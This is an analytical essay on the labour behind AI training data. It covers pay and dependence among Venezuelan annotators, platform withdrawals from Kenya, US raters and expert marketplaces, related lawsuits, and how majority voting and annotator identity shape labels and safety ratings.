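One comparison strongly supports Volpi's point. Platform workers interviewed by Posada and Milagros Miceli, a sociologist in Berlin, earned about $20 a week on average, while Venezuela's minimum wage was worth about $1 a month. But hardly anyone could live on the minimum wage. The average Venezuelan wage was about $138 a month in 2022, and the workers whom Tubaro and colleagues surveyed averaged $70 a month from data work. That comparison understates how well data work pays, because more than a third of them did fewer than ten tasks a month.

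Scale told MIT Technology Review in 2022 that its Venezuelan workers earned a little over 90 cents an hour. At 40 hours a week, that comes to about $156 a month, slightly more than the average wage. Few workers could count on 40 hours of tasks, though, and any unpaid waiting would lower the hourly rate. A reporter who opened a Remotasks account in Venezuela earned 11 cents in her first two hours, which included a tutorial.

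Workers' choices also support the reply. Rodrigo quit his job as an information technology consultant because he could earn dollars only through a platform. Fuentes had many complaints about Appen but said, "I've survived because of this platform." If the platforms had refused to take Venezuelans in 2020, most of these workers would have been worse off.

All of this is consistent with Posada's argument. He describes the platforms as a viable source of income for many Venezuelans, but objects to the terms they could impose on people who had no other. The survey by Tubaro and colleagues, which used the same questionnaire in each country, allows a rough test. In Argentina, 31 per cent of data workers relied on data work as their main income, and most saved what they earned. In Venezuela, 75 per cent relied on it, and 68 per cent spent the money on necessities. Half of the Venezuelans did more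 than 20 tasks a month, compared with 19 per cent of the Argentines, yet Venezuelans earned less on average ($70 against $83).

Tubaro and colleagues attribute this partly to Venezuelans' willingness to take very low-paid work, such as solving websites' anti-bot puzzles for $0.50 to $1.50 per thousand. A few high earners distort the averages, so the gap of $13 means little by itself. The pattern still fits Posada's account, in which dependence gives a platform monopsony power because workers stay when pay falls. Because the other options were so poor, the work could be both badly paid and the best available.

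### An instruction about race

Dependence also affected the labels. For *The Data-Production Dispositif*, Miceli and Posada analysed 210 instruction documents and interviewed 41 data workers, six managers and eight people who commission data work, across Posada's three platforms and an Argentine outsourcing firm, which they call Alamo. "Dispositif" is the philosopher Michel Foucault's word for a set of texts, habits and tools that together make one way of doing things seem natural. In data work, the set consists of the requester's instructions, the workers' need for money, and the software that presents the categories and scores the answers.

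In one task, workers had to label faces by race for a facial recognition system. The options were White, African American, Latinx or Hispanic, Asian, Indian, and Ambiguous. Workers had to pick exactly one, and could use "Ambiguous" only for people whose race they could not identify.

The software did not let workers on these platforms change the labels or suggest others. Suppose a worker in Caracas has to label a face that could belong to one of her Black neighbours. She could choose "African American", which fits the person's colour but names a group in another country, or "Latinx or Hispanic", which fits the neighbour's origin but includes people of every colour. Either could be right. "Ambiguous" would not help, because she can recognise the person easily and her difficulty is with the list of labels.

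The scoring system then pushes her towards one answer. The platforms repeated items after a while and treated a different answer as spam. They also checked workers' answers by mixing in items the client had already labelled. If the client has labelled such faces "African American", a worker who consistently chooses "Latinx or Hispanic" will fail this check every time and may lose access to the task. From the interviews and earlier research on Mechanical Turk, Miceli and Posada conclude that the platforms also compared workers' answers with each other and took the most common one as correct.

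A worker's safest strategy is to guess what the client or the other workers would choose. Workers wrote guides in Spanish to help each other do this. The finished data could then show high agreement even if many annotators thought the categories made no sense, and the client would see no sign of a problem. A worker called Juan said asking a question in Workerhub's official chat could get someone banned.

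Other tasks wasted workers' more specific knowledge. Gonzalo, who labelled hate speech, said requesters would not count a sentence like "kick the latinos out" as hateful, although a Latino reader would understand it differently. Yolima often lost points on pictures of bathrooms because the American labels did not match the fittings she knew at home.

It is reasonable to ask annotators to use fixed categories, because if some label a police car as a police car and others as an ordinary car, the model learns the difference badly. Cecilia, who worked for Tasksource, said her trainers gave this reason when they told her to think like a machine. But consistent labelling doesn't require banning annotators from questioning the definitions. One requester of road images first told workers how to label pedestrians sitting on the ground or on a bench, and later had to add a label for people lying down.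 Annotators who see homeless people in the footage every day could have pointed out the missing label.

Miceli and Posada found some better arrangements. Clickrating gave workers space for substantial comments on search results. At Alamo, managers wrote instructions together with the firm's largest client, and in one project the workers created their own categories for vehicles on a road. They argued at length about which words the client would accept as neutral Spanish. This was the only time the researchers saw workers there help write a taxonomy.

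The eight people who commissioned data work said that platforms were cheaper but outsourcing firms delivered better quality, which they attributed to stable teams and direct contact with managers. These were opinions, and the study did not test how accurate the labels were or how models trained on them behaved. It shows that the platforms discouraged corrections, but not whether those corrections would have improved the data.

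### How Remotasks left

The Venezuelans Posada interviewed depended heavily on platform income, their relatives supported the work without pay, and platforms could ban the workers without giving a reason. Posada found most of them through workers' online groups, so the sample probably under-represents people who worked in isolation and could exaggerate how much workers helped each other. But Tubaro and colleagues, who recruited through a platform instead, found that Venezuelans joined such groups more often than workers of any other nationality they surveyed.

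Interviews with workers in one country can't show that the whole industry seeks out countries in crisis. That would require evidence of how companies choose countries and what they do when conditions change, some of which comes from the case of Remotasks.

In March 2020 Remotasks launched Remotasks Plus, a programme that offered Venezuelans training, a minimum hourly wage and bonuses. Scale presented it as a way to help people through a historic hardship. The company later gave researchers its records of every participant's hours, quality scores, bonuses and payments. In *How do platforms pay data workers?*, Posada, Quijano and Tubaro found that the number of participants grew steadily during 2020, that many made the programme their main source of income, and that the rules for bonuses and penalties were unclear. These findings are more reliable than workers' recollections because they come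 from the platform's own data.

The terms then worsened. The programme stopped paying for time beyond 60 hours a week, and at the start of 2021 Scale cut the bonuses. Participation fell, and in April 2021 Scale closed the programme and moved everyone back to ordinary piecework. It told workers in a chat channel that the programme had been an experiment and was now over. Many said they never received their last payment, while Scale said its records showed nothing outstanding. Some workers on one platform in Posada's study had proposed a strike, but it never took place because they depended too much on the income. *Uninvited protagonists* likewise finds that Venezuelan data workers were better at coping with and working around the platforms' rules than at openly resisting.

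Remotasks stayed in Venezuela after the programme closed, but the country's share of its logins fell as the company recruited elsewhere. It ran training in Nairobi and advertised to Kenyans, then left Kenya. *Popular online gig site Remotasks ceases Kenyan operations* (Wanga, 2024) reproduces the email to workers: "We are discontinuing operations in your current location effective March 8, 2024." The email said the company had removed them from their projects and would pay them for completed work, but gave no specific reason. By the following Tuesday, Kenyans trying to open the website saw a message that they had been blocked, according to Citizen Digital's *Remotasks users unable to access popular online gig site*.

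Workers in Nigeria and Pakistan lost access the same month. Many found out only when they tried to log in, according to Gold, a technology journalist summarising an investigation by the news site Rest of World. A company spokesperson blamed the lack of warning on an administrative error and said the shutdowns were for "enhanced security protocols". The company also blocked new sign-ups in Thailand, India, Poland and Vietnam.

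Scale later told AFP, in the report that Casilli reproduces, that it had reduced its presence in Kenya and closed workers' accounts for breaking its rules. This explanation and the one about security might both refer to fraud, since some workers on such platforms bought accounts or hid their location to get better tasks. But fraud can't explain why workers who had broken no rules also lost access. CBS News reports that the shutdown locked out every Kenyan worker and came as some of them were complaining publicly about pay.

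The company and its workers also disagree about pay. Scale says it paid for all completed tasks that met its guidelines. In an account published by the Data Workers' Inquiry, a project in which data workers study their own industry, a Kenyan worker describes how the payment company AirTM froze workers' wallets and returned the money to Remotasks, on the grounds that the workers had obtained it improperly. In September 2023, six months before the closures, Scale AI's *Scale and Remotasks* (2023) had complained of "misunderstandings and mischaracterizations" about how the company paid workers. The company said it reviewed pay every quarter to keep it fair, but fair rates do little for workers who can no longer log in.

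These withdrawals show how easily a platform can replace a whole country's workers. They are weaker evidence that platforms always move towards the deepest crisis, since wages were also low in Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan. Posada's argument fits Scale's arrival in Venezuela better than its departure from Kenya. Demand can also disappear without any platform leaving. Venezuelan workers have since told Rest of World that generative AI has made their tasks scarce and poorly paid.

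Under Scale AI's *Working Location Policy* (2024), issued a month before the closures, the countries eligible for its generative AI projects may vary by project. Workers can't change countries so easily, because they may log in only from the country where they registered, and those who move must first show an identity document issued by their new country's government.

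## Raters and expert trainers in the United States

Scale AI also hires people in the United States, where data workers earn many times what Venezuelans did. Developers increasingly want US workers who have a degree or a profession. So far, expertise has raised pay for some of these workers but given them little security, even though they should be hard to replace when a client needs, for example, a cardiologist's judgement.

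### A union's survey

The Alphabet Workers Union, part of CWA, and TechEquity, which campaigns for economic fairness in the technology industry, surveyed 160 American data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them for about an hour each. They tested the questionnaire on union members, then shared it on social media and through workers' networks. Respondents worked for 28 intermediaries, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize.

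The Alphabet Workers Union has a stake in the results, because it organises raters at GlobalLogic and its press release, *New Report Details Exploitative Working Conditions of U.S. Data Workers* (2025), calls on data workers to join it. People with grievances were probably more likely to answer, so the percentages describe the respondents and not American data workers in general. A few figures also conflict. For example, independent contractors make up 23 per cent of respondents in one passage and 19 per cent in another.

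Respondents earned a median of $15 an hour and had a median of 29 paid hours a week. CWA multiplies these medians by 52 weeks to get $22,620 a year, which is an illustration more than a measured income. Part-time employees earned $14.60 an hour and full-time employees $21. Contractors earned about as much as full-time employees, but only 21 contractors gave a figure. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance.

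Two thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26 per cent spent more than eight. Only 30 per cent said they were paid for this time. Someone who works 29 hours at $15 an hour and waits another eight without pay earns $11.76 an hour overall. More than half also took unpaid qualification tests, sometimes for projects that then had no work for them.

Only 14 per cent of respondents called their employers' requirements for staying in good standing completely clear. Nearly a third had been suspended, usually without pay. A former worker on Outlier, one of Scale AI's platforms, lost access for three months and received what looked like a template reply from support. A manager eventually restored the account, which led the worker to suspect that an automatic flag had caused the suspension.

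Another former Outlier worker, a business expert, described losing marks from a reviewer who had no expertise in business. Managers advised workers in this position to raise their average by completing more tasks, because appeals took too much labour. Requesters on Mechanical Turk left workers' emails unread for the same reason. Expertise could also go unused. A scientist with a doctorate told CWA that recruiters had wanted specialists in particular areas of biology, but that apart from one task, everyone did the same work, with or without an advanced degree.

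According to the report, 87 per cent of respondents regularly received tasks for which they had not had adequate training. "Regularly" seems too strong, because the figure appears to include everyone who did not answer "never". Still, about 46 per cent said it happened several times a week or more.

Many respondents wanted to keep these jobs if pay and conditions improved. They valued working from home and choosing their hours, and a third reported a disability. One rater had left an on-campus job after catching Covid three times, with worse lasting symptoms each time. But only three of 42 disabled respondents had any formal accommodation from their employer.

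### Google's raters at GlobalLogic

GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of Hitachi, supplies people who rate and correct answers from Google's chatbot Gemini and the AI summaries in Google's search results. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces a Guardian investigation by Varsha Bansal, who spoke to ten current and former workers. They said GlobalLogic began in 2023 with 25 "super raters", many of them teachers, and expanded the team to almost 2,000. Some had doctorates in physics or master's degrees in fine arts. Pay started at $21 an hour for super raters and $16 for generalists.

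A rater typically sees a prompt and two answers, picks the answer that better fits the guidelines and marks any violations. Other raters judge the same item, and if they disagree, they meet to settle on a rating. One worker said that in practice "the more domineering of the two bullied the other into changing their answers." The agreed rating can therefore depend on who was more forceful, and the disagreement disappears from the data.

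GlobalLogic recruited for expertise but often gave people work outside it. Until December 2024, Google let raters skip prompts they lacked the knowledge to judge. It then told them to rate the parts they understood and add a note about the rest. One super rater had to check answers on astrophysics and mathematics, subjects he knew nothing about. Rebecca Jackson-Artis, a writer with less than a week's training, had to enter details of chemotherapy for bladder cancer.

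Google replied that ratings are "one of many aggregated data points" and do not directly affect its algorithms or models. Aggregation reduces the harm from one careless rater, but it helps much less if most raters share the same gap in knowledge. Ten people who know nothing about oncology may all approve the same plausible mistake, and averaging their ratings will not reveal it.

Time limits made careful checking harder. One rater's time to read, check and rate answers of about 500 words fell from 30 minutes per task when she started to 15 minutes six months later. Another super rater, Andrew Lauzon, said in an interview quoted by CWA that workers who didn't know something were told to ask Gemini instead of doing their own research. If they did, Google was paying for human checks of its model that relied on the model's own answers.

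GlobalLogic could also replace experienced raters with cheaper ones. The first full-time super raters earned $28–32 an hour, according to a Wired investigation summarised in Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*. GlobalLogic paid those it later hired through outside contractors $18–22, roughly a third less. Workers said layoffs during 2025 cut the whole rating workforce to about 1,500.

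The workers' union linked some of this to organising, alleging in a complaint described by Fortune (2025) that GlobalLogic illegally silenced workers who discussed pay. Ricardo Levario, who led a team of super raters, said the company introduced a new policy on "social spaces" after he circulated a union survey about pay and conditions. GlobalLogic declined to comment to the Guardian.

### Problems and rubrics

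Raters at GlobalLogic mostly judge what a model has written. Developers now also pay doctors, lawyers, scientists and programmers to produce the material that models learn from. Contrary Research, the research arm of an investment firm, describes this work largely from company information. It says experts write and rank answers, and also build simulated workplaces in which an AI system practises tasks such as handling customer complaints.

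They also write rubrics, which are lists of separate criteria for scoring an answer. A tax lawyer might invent a problem about selling a family business and write ten criteria, such as identifying the right tax year, mentioning a certain exemption and not recommending an illegal transfer. A second AI model checks each answer against the list. If all the criteria count equally, an answer that meets seven scores 0.7. The developer then trains the first model to give higher-scoring answers.

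Writing the rubric takes the lawyer's knowledge, because a generalist would not know which exemption to look for. But once she has written it, the developer can use it to score thousands of answers without her. Mercor built APEX, a test of professional work, in this way. About 100 experts contributed 200 cases with an average of 29 criteria each. Contractors on Mercor sign an agreement that assigns away the intellectual property in their work, so they cannot charge again each time someone uses it.

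Rubrics are also more practical than a simple choice between two answers, because an engineer can read the criteria, see why an answer lost marks and ask the expert to correct a bad criterion. That gives experts more influence over the definition of a good answer than annotators have when they receive a fixed taxonomy, although this influence depends on whether the client invites them back.

### Recruiting and watching experts

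Three college students founded Mercor in 2023 to match software developers in India with American start-ups. The company later began supplying experts to AI developers. An applicant creates a profile and has a 20-minute video interview with an AI voice agent, which reads the applicant's CV, asks about particular skills and follows up on the answers. Some jobs also require a written exercise. Applicants can retake an interview up to three times.

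Those selected go through identity and background checks before they can log hours. Mercor reuses a passed assessment for similar jobs, so a doctor who has shown she can reason about diagnoses does not have to prove it again. This saves her unpaid testing time. It also means Mercor has other doctors ready to replace her if she leaves.

A specialist can be rare in the labour market and still be easy to replace on a platform that has already interviewed many others like her. Contrary Research puts the average time to fill an ordinary job at 63.5 days, and an employer that has waited that long for a specialist has good reason to keep her. Mercor, by contrast, had already assessed 468,000 applicants by February 2025.

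Surge AI, an older rival, has a network of about a million annotators and earned $1.2 billion in revenue in 2024, according to the same profile. Its clients have included Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic. Micro1 interviews applicants with an AI recruiter called Zara. Handshake began as a careers site for students and can contact 18 million students and graduates.

Platforms must also check that experts do the work themselves. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026) reports that contractors were removed from ChatGPT projects for using AI to complete evaluation tasks. Internal rules prohibited ChatGPT, the writing assistant Grammarly and even AI detectors. As on Mechanical Turk, the ban is reasonable, but enforcing it can involve close surveillance. Workers allege in lawsuits that Mercor and Scale AI took screenshots of their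 computers.

### What the work pays

AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* collects advertised rates from platforms' public job boards. On 4 December 2026 it listed 3,988 open jobs with an hourly rate. Advertised pay varied widely within the same field. In medicine and nursing, Handshake advertised a median of $180 an hour and Invisible $37. In law, the highest platform median was $141 and the lowest $20, although part of that gap may come from hiring in different countries.

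| Work | Hourly pay | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Law, medicine and finance at Surge AI, open to US residents | $300 | Median advertised rate, December 2026 (AITraining.jobs) |
| Law, medicine and finance at Volga Partners, open to US residents | $24 | Median advertised rate, December 2026 (AITraining.jobs) |
| Mathematics and science on all platforms, open to US residents | $90 | Median advertised rate, December 2026 (AITraining.jobs) |
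| All experts at Mercor | $85 | Average from company information, October 2025 (Contrary Research) |
| Super raters at GlobalLogic | From $21 | Workers' accounts, 2025 (Casilli) |
| Generalist raters at GlobalLogic | From $16 | Workers' accounts, 2025 (Casilli) |
| Respondents to the union survey | $15 | Median reported by workers, 2025 (CWA) |

A platform's advertised pay rate does not show how many applicants it accepts or how many hours they get. Mercor's own figures suggest that its contractors get few hours. In October 2025 it was paying over $1.5 million a day to roughly 30,000 active contractors. That is about $50 each per day, or 35 minutes' work at the average rate of $85 an hour.

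This calculation is rough, because some people on the platform were probably working full days while others did nothing, and the daily total may have been well above $1.5 million. Still, an expert who expects $85 an hour to add up to $170,000 a year will probably be disappointed. The rates suit a doctor who wants a few extra hours much better than a laid-off analyst who needs a steady income.

### From Musen to Nova

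Much of the work on expert marketplaces is not expert work. In 2025 Mercor paid thousands of contractors $21 an hour to analyse videos for Meta's Instagram and Facebook on a project called Musen. Contractors had expected the project to last until December, but on 11 November Mercor told them it was over because of "project scope changes" (Ngo, 2025, *World’s youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*, drawing on reports by Business Insider and Forbes).

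Soon afterwards, Mercor offered them work on a new project, Nova, at $16 an hour. One contractor who accepted said the tasks were nearly identical. Another told Forbes that "you don't just dump thousands of people."

A Mercor spokesperson called the contractors' claims inaccurate but did not say which ones. Brendan Foody, the company's chief executive, said the job description and introductory materials had made clear that Musen was temporary. In an email, Mercor said that Nova would provide "greater earning stability and consistent access to work".

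The company could be right about stability. Some contractors said Musen had recently paused and that they had not received all the hours they were promised. Someone who worked 20 hours a week at $21 an hour earned $420. To earn the same at $16, they would have had to work just over 26 hours, and Nova would have had to supply about 31 per cent more work.

A warning that a project is temporary also doesn't explain why similar work should pay 24 per cent less. Meta may have reduced what it paid Mercor, Mercor may have kept a larger share, or the new work may have been simpler than the contractor believed. What Meta paid for either project is not public. But Mercor could clearly end thousands of contracts at once and expect enough of the same people to consider a worse offer.

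### Misclassification and the data breach

Most of these marketplaces hire people as independent contractors, who generally have no right to a minimum wage, overtime or sick pay. California law presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves that the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business, and has an independent business doing the same kind of work. The second condition is especially hard to meet for a company that sells labelled data and hires people to label it.

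Steve McKinney, a former worker, sued Scale AI for misclassification in December 2024. New England Biz Law Update's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025) reports that he alleged Scale recruited people with promises of $25–40 an hour, then used an algorithm to reduce or deny payments. He also alleged that Scale cut pay when tasks ran longer than its estimates and moved workers to lower-paying projects without notice. Scale disputed the claims.

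Scale AI later agreed to pay $12.5 million to people who had worked for it while living in California between December 2020 and February 2026. According to King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, a San Francisco court gave the settlement preliminary approval. Scale denies liability, and the settlement does not decide whether its workers were legally employees. King & Siegel, a law firm that represents workers in such cases, takes the payment as a sign that Scale faced a serious risk of losing, though companies also settle to avoid the cost of a trial.

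Employee status would not end every dispute about unpaid time. Gazetteer SF reports on another suit, by a woman who says she worked for Scale as a full-time employee. She alleges that the company's tracking software did not count meetings and phone calls, and that it did not pay employees for time beyond a task's allotment. Gazetteer SF also reported that the US Department of Labor had dropped its investigation of Scale.

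Workers brought similar misclassification claims against Surge AI in San Francisco in May 2025, and a suit filed in Texas a year later makes such claims against Mercor. The claims against both companies remain allegations. *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says* (Koo, 2026) reports the allegation that Mercor wrongly treated more than 30,000 people as contractors to avoid payroll taxes and benefits. A month later, Mercor asked the judge to send the case to private arbitration, according to *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit* (Morse, 2026). Arbitration often requires workers to bring claims one at a time, which few will do over a modest sum.

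Mercor also faces lawsuits over a data breach in March 2026, which it has confirmed. HR Dive reports that Mercor was one of thousands of companies affected when hackers exploited LiteLLM, open-source software that connects programs to AI models. Contractors filed at least four suits in California in April, claiming that Mercor had failed to protect their data. One suit alleges that the breach affected more than 40,000 people, according to Claim Depot's *Mercor class action alleges AI startup failed to protect data*.

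By late April, plaintiffs had filed at least seven suits. According to a Wall Street Journal report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the exposed material allegedly included recorded job interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of workers' computers. One plaintiff also accuses Mercor of sharing applicants' background checks with partners in violation of federal rules. No court had ruled on these claims when the suits were reported, and the data breach alone doesn't prove that Mercor was negligent or collected the data unlawfully.

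If the allegations about the stolen files are correct, the system that makes workers easy to hire also put them at risk. A marketplace that keeps interviews, identity checks and work records can fill a vacancy quickly, but a thief can take all of them together. Leaving the platform would not remove the risk for a worker whose face is in the stolen files, because she can't change it. Meta paused its work with Mercor after the breach, so contractors on its projects could also lose income because of a security failure they had no part in.

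### Whether models have replaced generalists

In September 2025 xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, laid off about 500 data workers, roughly a third of its annotation team. The company said it would put less emphasis on general tutors and expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold. This is strong evidence that xAI wanted different workers, but weaker evidence that a model had taken over the generalists' tasks, since xAI could have decided that it needed less of that data.

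Scale AI's cuts in July 2025 are even harder to interpret because they followed the loss of Google as a client, and some of that work probably moved to Scale's competitors. Amazon's closure of Mechanical Turk in 2026 also had several plausible causes.

Rubrics provide more direct evidence, because a model that scores thousands of answers against a lawyer's criteria does work that a developer would otherwise have to give to human raters. Some workers have helped build such systems. One rater on a Google project told CWA that she and her colleagues had "rated AI tasks that were literally about rating AI tasks". Outlook Business also reports an allegation that GlobalLogic's raters were training a system that could replace them.

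A model can replace people without matching the quality of their work if the client accepts lower quality. Tahlia Kirk, a technical writer for Accenture on Google projects, said her team's AI tool could not check all 400 style guidelines. She had expected this to protect the writers' jobs, but the guidelines were being cut to about 200.

Models have taken over some text scoring, but developers still pay generalists for their judgement on many other tasks, often at low rates. Two months after xAI's layoffs, Mercor was offering thousands of people video work at $16 an hour. In December 2026 one platform advertised English-language jobs at a median of $12.

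### What expertise changes

Hiring experts does the most to stop workers' knowledge from being treated as interchangeable, at least when the task uses that knowledge. The tax lawyer who writes a rubric decides what a correct answer must contain. The scientist in the union's survey also had specialist training, but almost none of the work used it.

Hiring experts makes labels only partly less interchangeable. A client who pays for a doctor's opinion accepts that a layperson's will not do, but usually still treats qualified doctors as interchangeable. Two good doctors may disagree about whether an answer should recommend a scan. If only one of them writes the rubric, the model learns that doctor's view and the developer never sees the disagreement.

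Workers remain easy to replace unless their specialism is very rare. The best-documented improvement in job security came from collective bargaining. In 2024, Google Help contractors at Accenture, represented by the Alphabet Workers Union, won a contract that required 30 days' notice of layoffs, provided six weeks' severance pay, and banned software that monitors keystrokes and mouse movements.

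## Tests of whether one annotator can replace another

When raters at GlobalLogic disagreed about an item, they had to discuss it until they agreed on one rating. Label aggregation, most simply by majority vote, is cheaper. It produces labels as good as an expert's for some tasks but reliably produces the wrong answer for others, where buying more labels makes the result worse.

### The majority vote

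Suppose a task has two possible labels, and five annotators work separately on the same item. Each is right 70 per cent of the time. The majority is right if at least three of them are, which can happen in three ways:

- exactly three are right: 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.309
- exactly four are right: 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.360
- all five are right: 0.7⁵ = 0.168

(There are 10 ways to choose which three are right, and 5 ways to choose which four.) The sum is 0.837, so the vote is right about 84 per cent of the time. With eleven annotators, this rises to 92 per cent. A requester can turn mediocre labels into good ones without learning anything about the people who supply them. The five can be different people for every item, so the requester has no statistical reason to keep any of them.

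Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, tested whether Mechanical Turk workers could replace expert annotators. They gave workers five language tasks that experts had already labelled, and collected ten answers for every item. In one task, workers scored 100 news headlines for six emotions and for how positive or negative they were overall. A single worker's scores had an average correlation of 0.43 with the experts' scores, compared with 0.58 for another expert (1 would be perfect agreement). Taking the mean of several workers' scores improved agreement, and on average it took four workers to match one expert. Two were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, but surprise took nine, and ten fell slightly short for fear.

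In another task, workers chose the meaning of the word "president" in 177 passages. The majority label differed from the expert label once, and in that case the expert label was wrong. All 21,690 labels in the study cost $25.82. Workers' low pay was part of the reason a requester could afford plenty of spare labels.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, since Mechanical Turk has closed and language models can do tasks like these, but one finding still complicates the case for interchangeable labels. Snow and colleagues trained a simple program to recognise emotions in headlines, and in five of seven comparisons, training on one worker's score per headline worked better than training on one expert's scores. They suggest that every annotator has some bias, including experts, and that the workers' scores were more useful because they came from many people whose differing biases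 partly cancelled out.

### Weighting annotators by their error rates

A simple majority vote counts a careful annotator and a careless one equally. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, worked out how to do better for medical records, where observers may record a patient's answer differently and nobody knows the true one. Their method estimates the true labels and each person's error rates together:

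1. Guess the true label of every item, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct, and count how often each annotator gives each label when the true label is, say, "toxic". This gives a table of error rates for each person.
3. Work out the labels again, giving more weight to annotators with low error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

In the simplest version, with two labels and one accuracy figure a for each annotator, a vote has the weight log(a / (1 − a)). An annotator who is right 90 per cent of the time has a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60 per cent of the time has a weight of 0.41, so one 90 per cent annotator narrowly outvotes five 60 per cent annotators. Someone who guesses at random has a weight of zero. Someone who is usually wrong has a negative weight, so their vote counts as evidence for the other label.

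Snow and colleagues used a variant that measured workers' error rates on items with expert labels. It raised accuracy over a simple majority vote by an average of 4.0 percentage points on one task and 3.4 on another. Weighting also gives requesters a reason to track individuals, because they need a fair number of answers from each person to estimate their error rates.

### When more labels make the result worse

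These calculations assume that each item has one correct label, that annotators' mistakes are independent, and that the majority is usually right.

Annotators often make related mistakes because they read the same unclear instructions, share a background or consult the same chatbot. If all five annotators made identical mistakes, their vote would be right 70 per cent of the time, no better than one person's answer. If their mistakes were identical on half the items and independent on the rest, the vote would be right about 77 per cent of the time.

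A majority vote fails more badly when most annotators lack knowledge that the item requires. Suppose a post contains an expression that local people recognise as a threat but outsiders take for a joke, and each annotator has only a 20 per cent chance of reading it correctly. The same sum now gives 0.051 + 0.006 + 0.0003, so a majority of five annotators is right about 6 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for a single annotator. With eleven annotators, the majority is right only about 1 per cent of the time.

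Dawid and Skene's method does not solve this problem. Suppose five annotators, only one of them local, label 100 posts, ten of which contain the expression. Everyone labels the other 90 correctly. On the ten, the four outsiders choose "joke" and the local annotator correctly chooses "threat". The method starts from the majority vote, so it estimates that the outsiders are right on all 100 posts and that she is right on only 90, which is the reverse of their true accuracy. Reweighting then reduces her influence further. Checking annotators against expert labels would help only if the expert knew the expression.

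Other items have no single correct label. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) distinguishes two reasons why annotators disagree. They may believe that different labels are correct, or they may express their own beliefs inconsistently because of slips or inattention. Each label therefore combines a shared judgement, a personal difference in interpretation and an error. Averaging many labels reduces the effect of errors, but it also hides the differences in interpretation. Whether that matters depends on the size of those differences, which several experiments have measured.

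### Attitudes and toxicity ratings

For *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 Americans to rate how offensive and how racist the same 15 social media posts were. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were in African American English and five contained swear words. Participants then answered questions about their identity and seven attitudes, such as how harmful they thought hate speech was.

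Participants' attitudes predicted their ratings of the anti-Black posts quite strongly. Those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated these posts as less racist. The correlation was −0.57, so racist beliefs accounted for about a third (0.57 squared) of the differences between participants' average ratings. Ratings of racism correlated with believing that hate speech is harmful (0.53) and with conservative politics (−0.44). More conservative participants also tended to rate posts in African American English as more toxic.

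Race made much less difference. Black participants rated the anti-Black posts slightly more offensive than white participants did, averaging 3.85 and 3.59 out of 5 respectively, a gap of 0.30 standard deviations. If both groups' ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Black participant would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen white one about 58 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. For ratings of how racist the posts were, the racial difference was not statistically significant.

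The first study by Sap and colleagues used fifteen hand-picked posts, which are not a typical dataset, and averaged each person's ratings over five posts, which makes correlations look stronger than they would be for a single label. They therefore ran a second study with 571 posts, 173 annotators and six ratings per post. Annotators with more racist beliefs again tended to give anti-Black posts lower ratings. Other associations were weaker, and some fell just short of statistical significance.

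The study also found that Perspective API, a popular program for detecting toxic language, gave anti-Black posts scores closer to the ratings of people with stronger racist beliefs. This shows that a toxicity score can reflect some people's judgement much better than others'. It doesn't prove that people with racist beliefs labelled the program's training data, because a program can also miss prejudice that contains no obvious insults.

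Politics matters for other kinds of post too, though not always in the same direction. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) examined labels for posts about US elections using Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1. It reports a V of 0.27 between annotators' ideology and whether they labelled a post as speculation, and 0.17 for hate speech. For party affiliation and conspiracy theories, V was only 0.07, and satire showed no notable differences. Republicans applied the hate speech label more often than other groups, whereas conservatives in Sap and colleagues' study saw less racism in anti-Black posts. People's reactions depend on the target of a post, so a rule such as "conservatives are less sensitive to hate speech" would fail.

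### The DICES safety ratings

Most datasets have three to five ratings per item, too few to tell a minority view from a careless answer. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes two sets of conversations for which Google researchers and a colleague at City, University of London collected far more. In these conversations, people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. For one set, 123 American raters each judged all 350 conversations. The researchers removed 19 of the raters for low-quality work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. For the other set, 173 raters in India and the United States supplied 60 to 70 ratings for each of 990 conversations.

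A safety expert at the company also labelled the 350 conversations, and five others checked the labels. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority label in 34 per cent of the conversations. The expert chose "unsafe" and the crowd chose "safe" in 30 per cent, and the reverse happened in 4 per cent.

The experts wrote the company's safety guidelines and may have been applying a policy that ordinary users don't share, so the 34 per cent is not an error rate for the crowd. Still, a developer that replaced one group's labels with the other's would get a noticeably different idea of safety.

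Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, describe a conversation in which a person suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully says it will wait for their return. Of 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. Seventy per cent of the 23 Black raters said "unsafe", compared with 36 per cent of the 25 white raters. If a developer drew five raters at random from a large pool in which each group split in these proportions, then by the earlier calculation five Black raters would produce a majority for "unsafe" about 84 per cent of the time, and five white raters about 25 per cent.

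Homan and colleagues chose that example because it was striking. Across all the conversations, race and gender had no clear separate effects, but combinations of the two mattered more. By their estimate, East Asian women were about half as likely as white men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than white raters to do so. These estimates are uncertain because the combined groups are small. The data include only 24 men and women in the "Asian" category.

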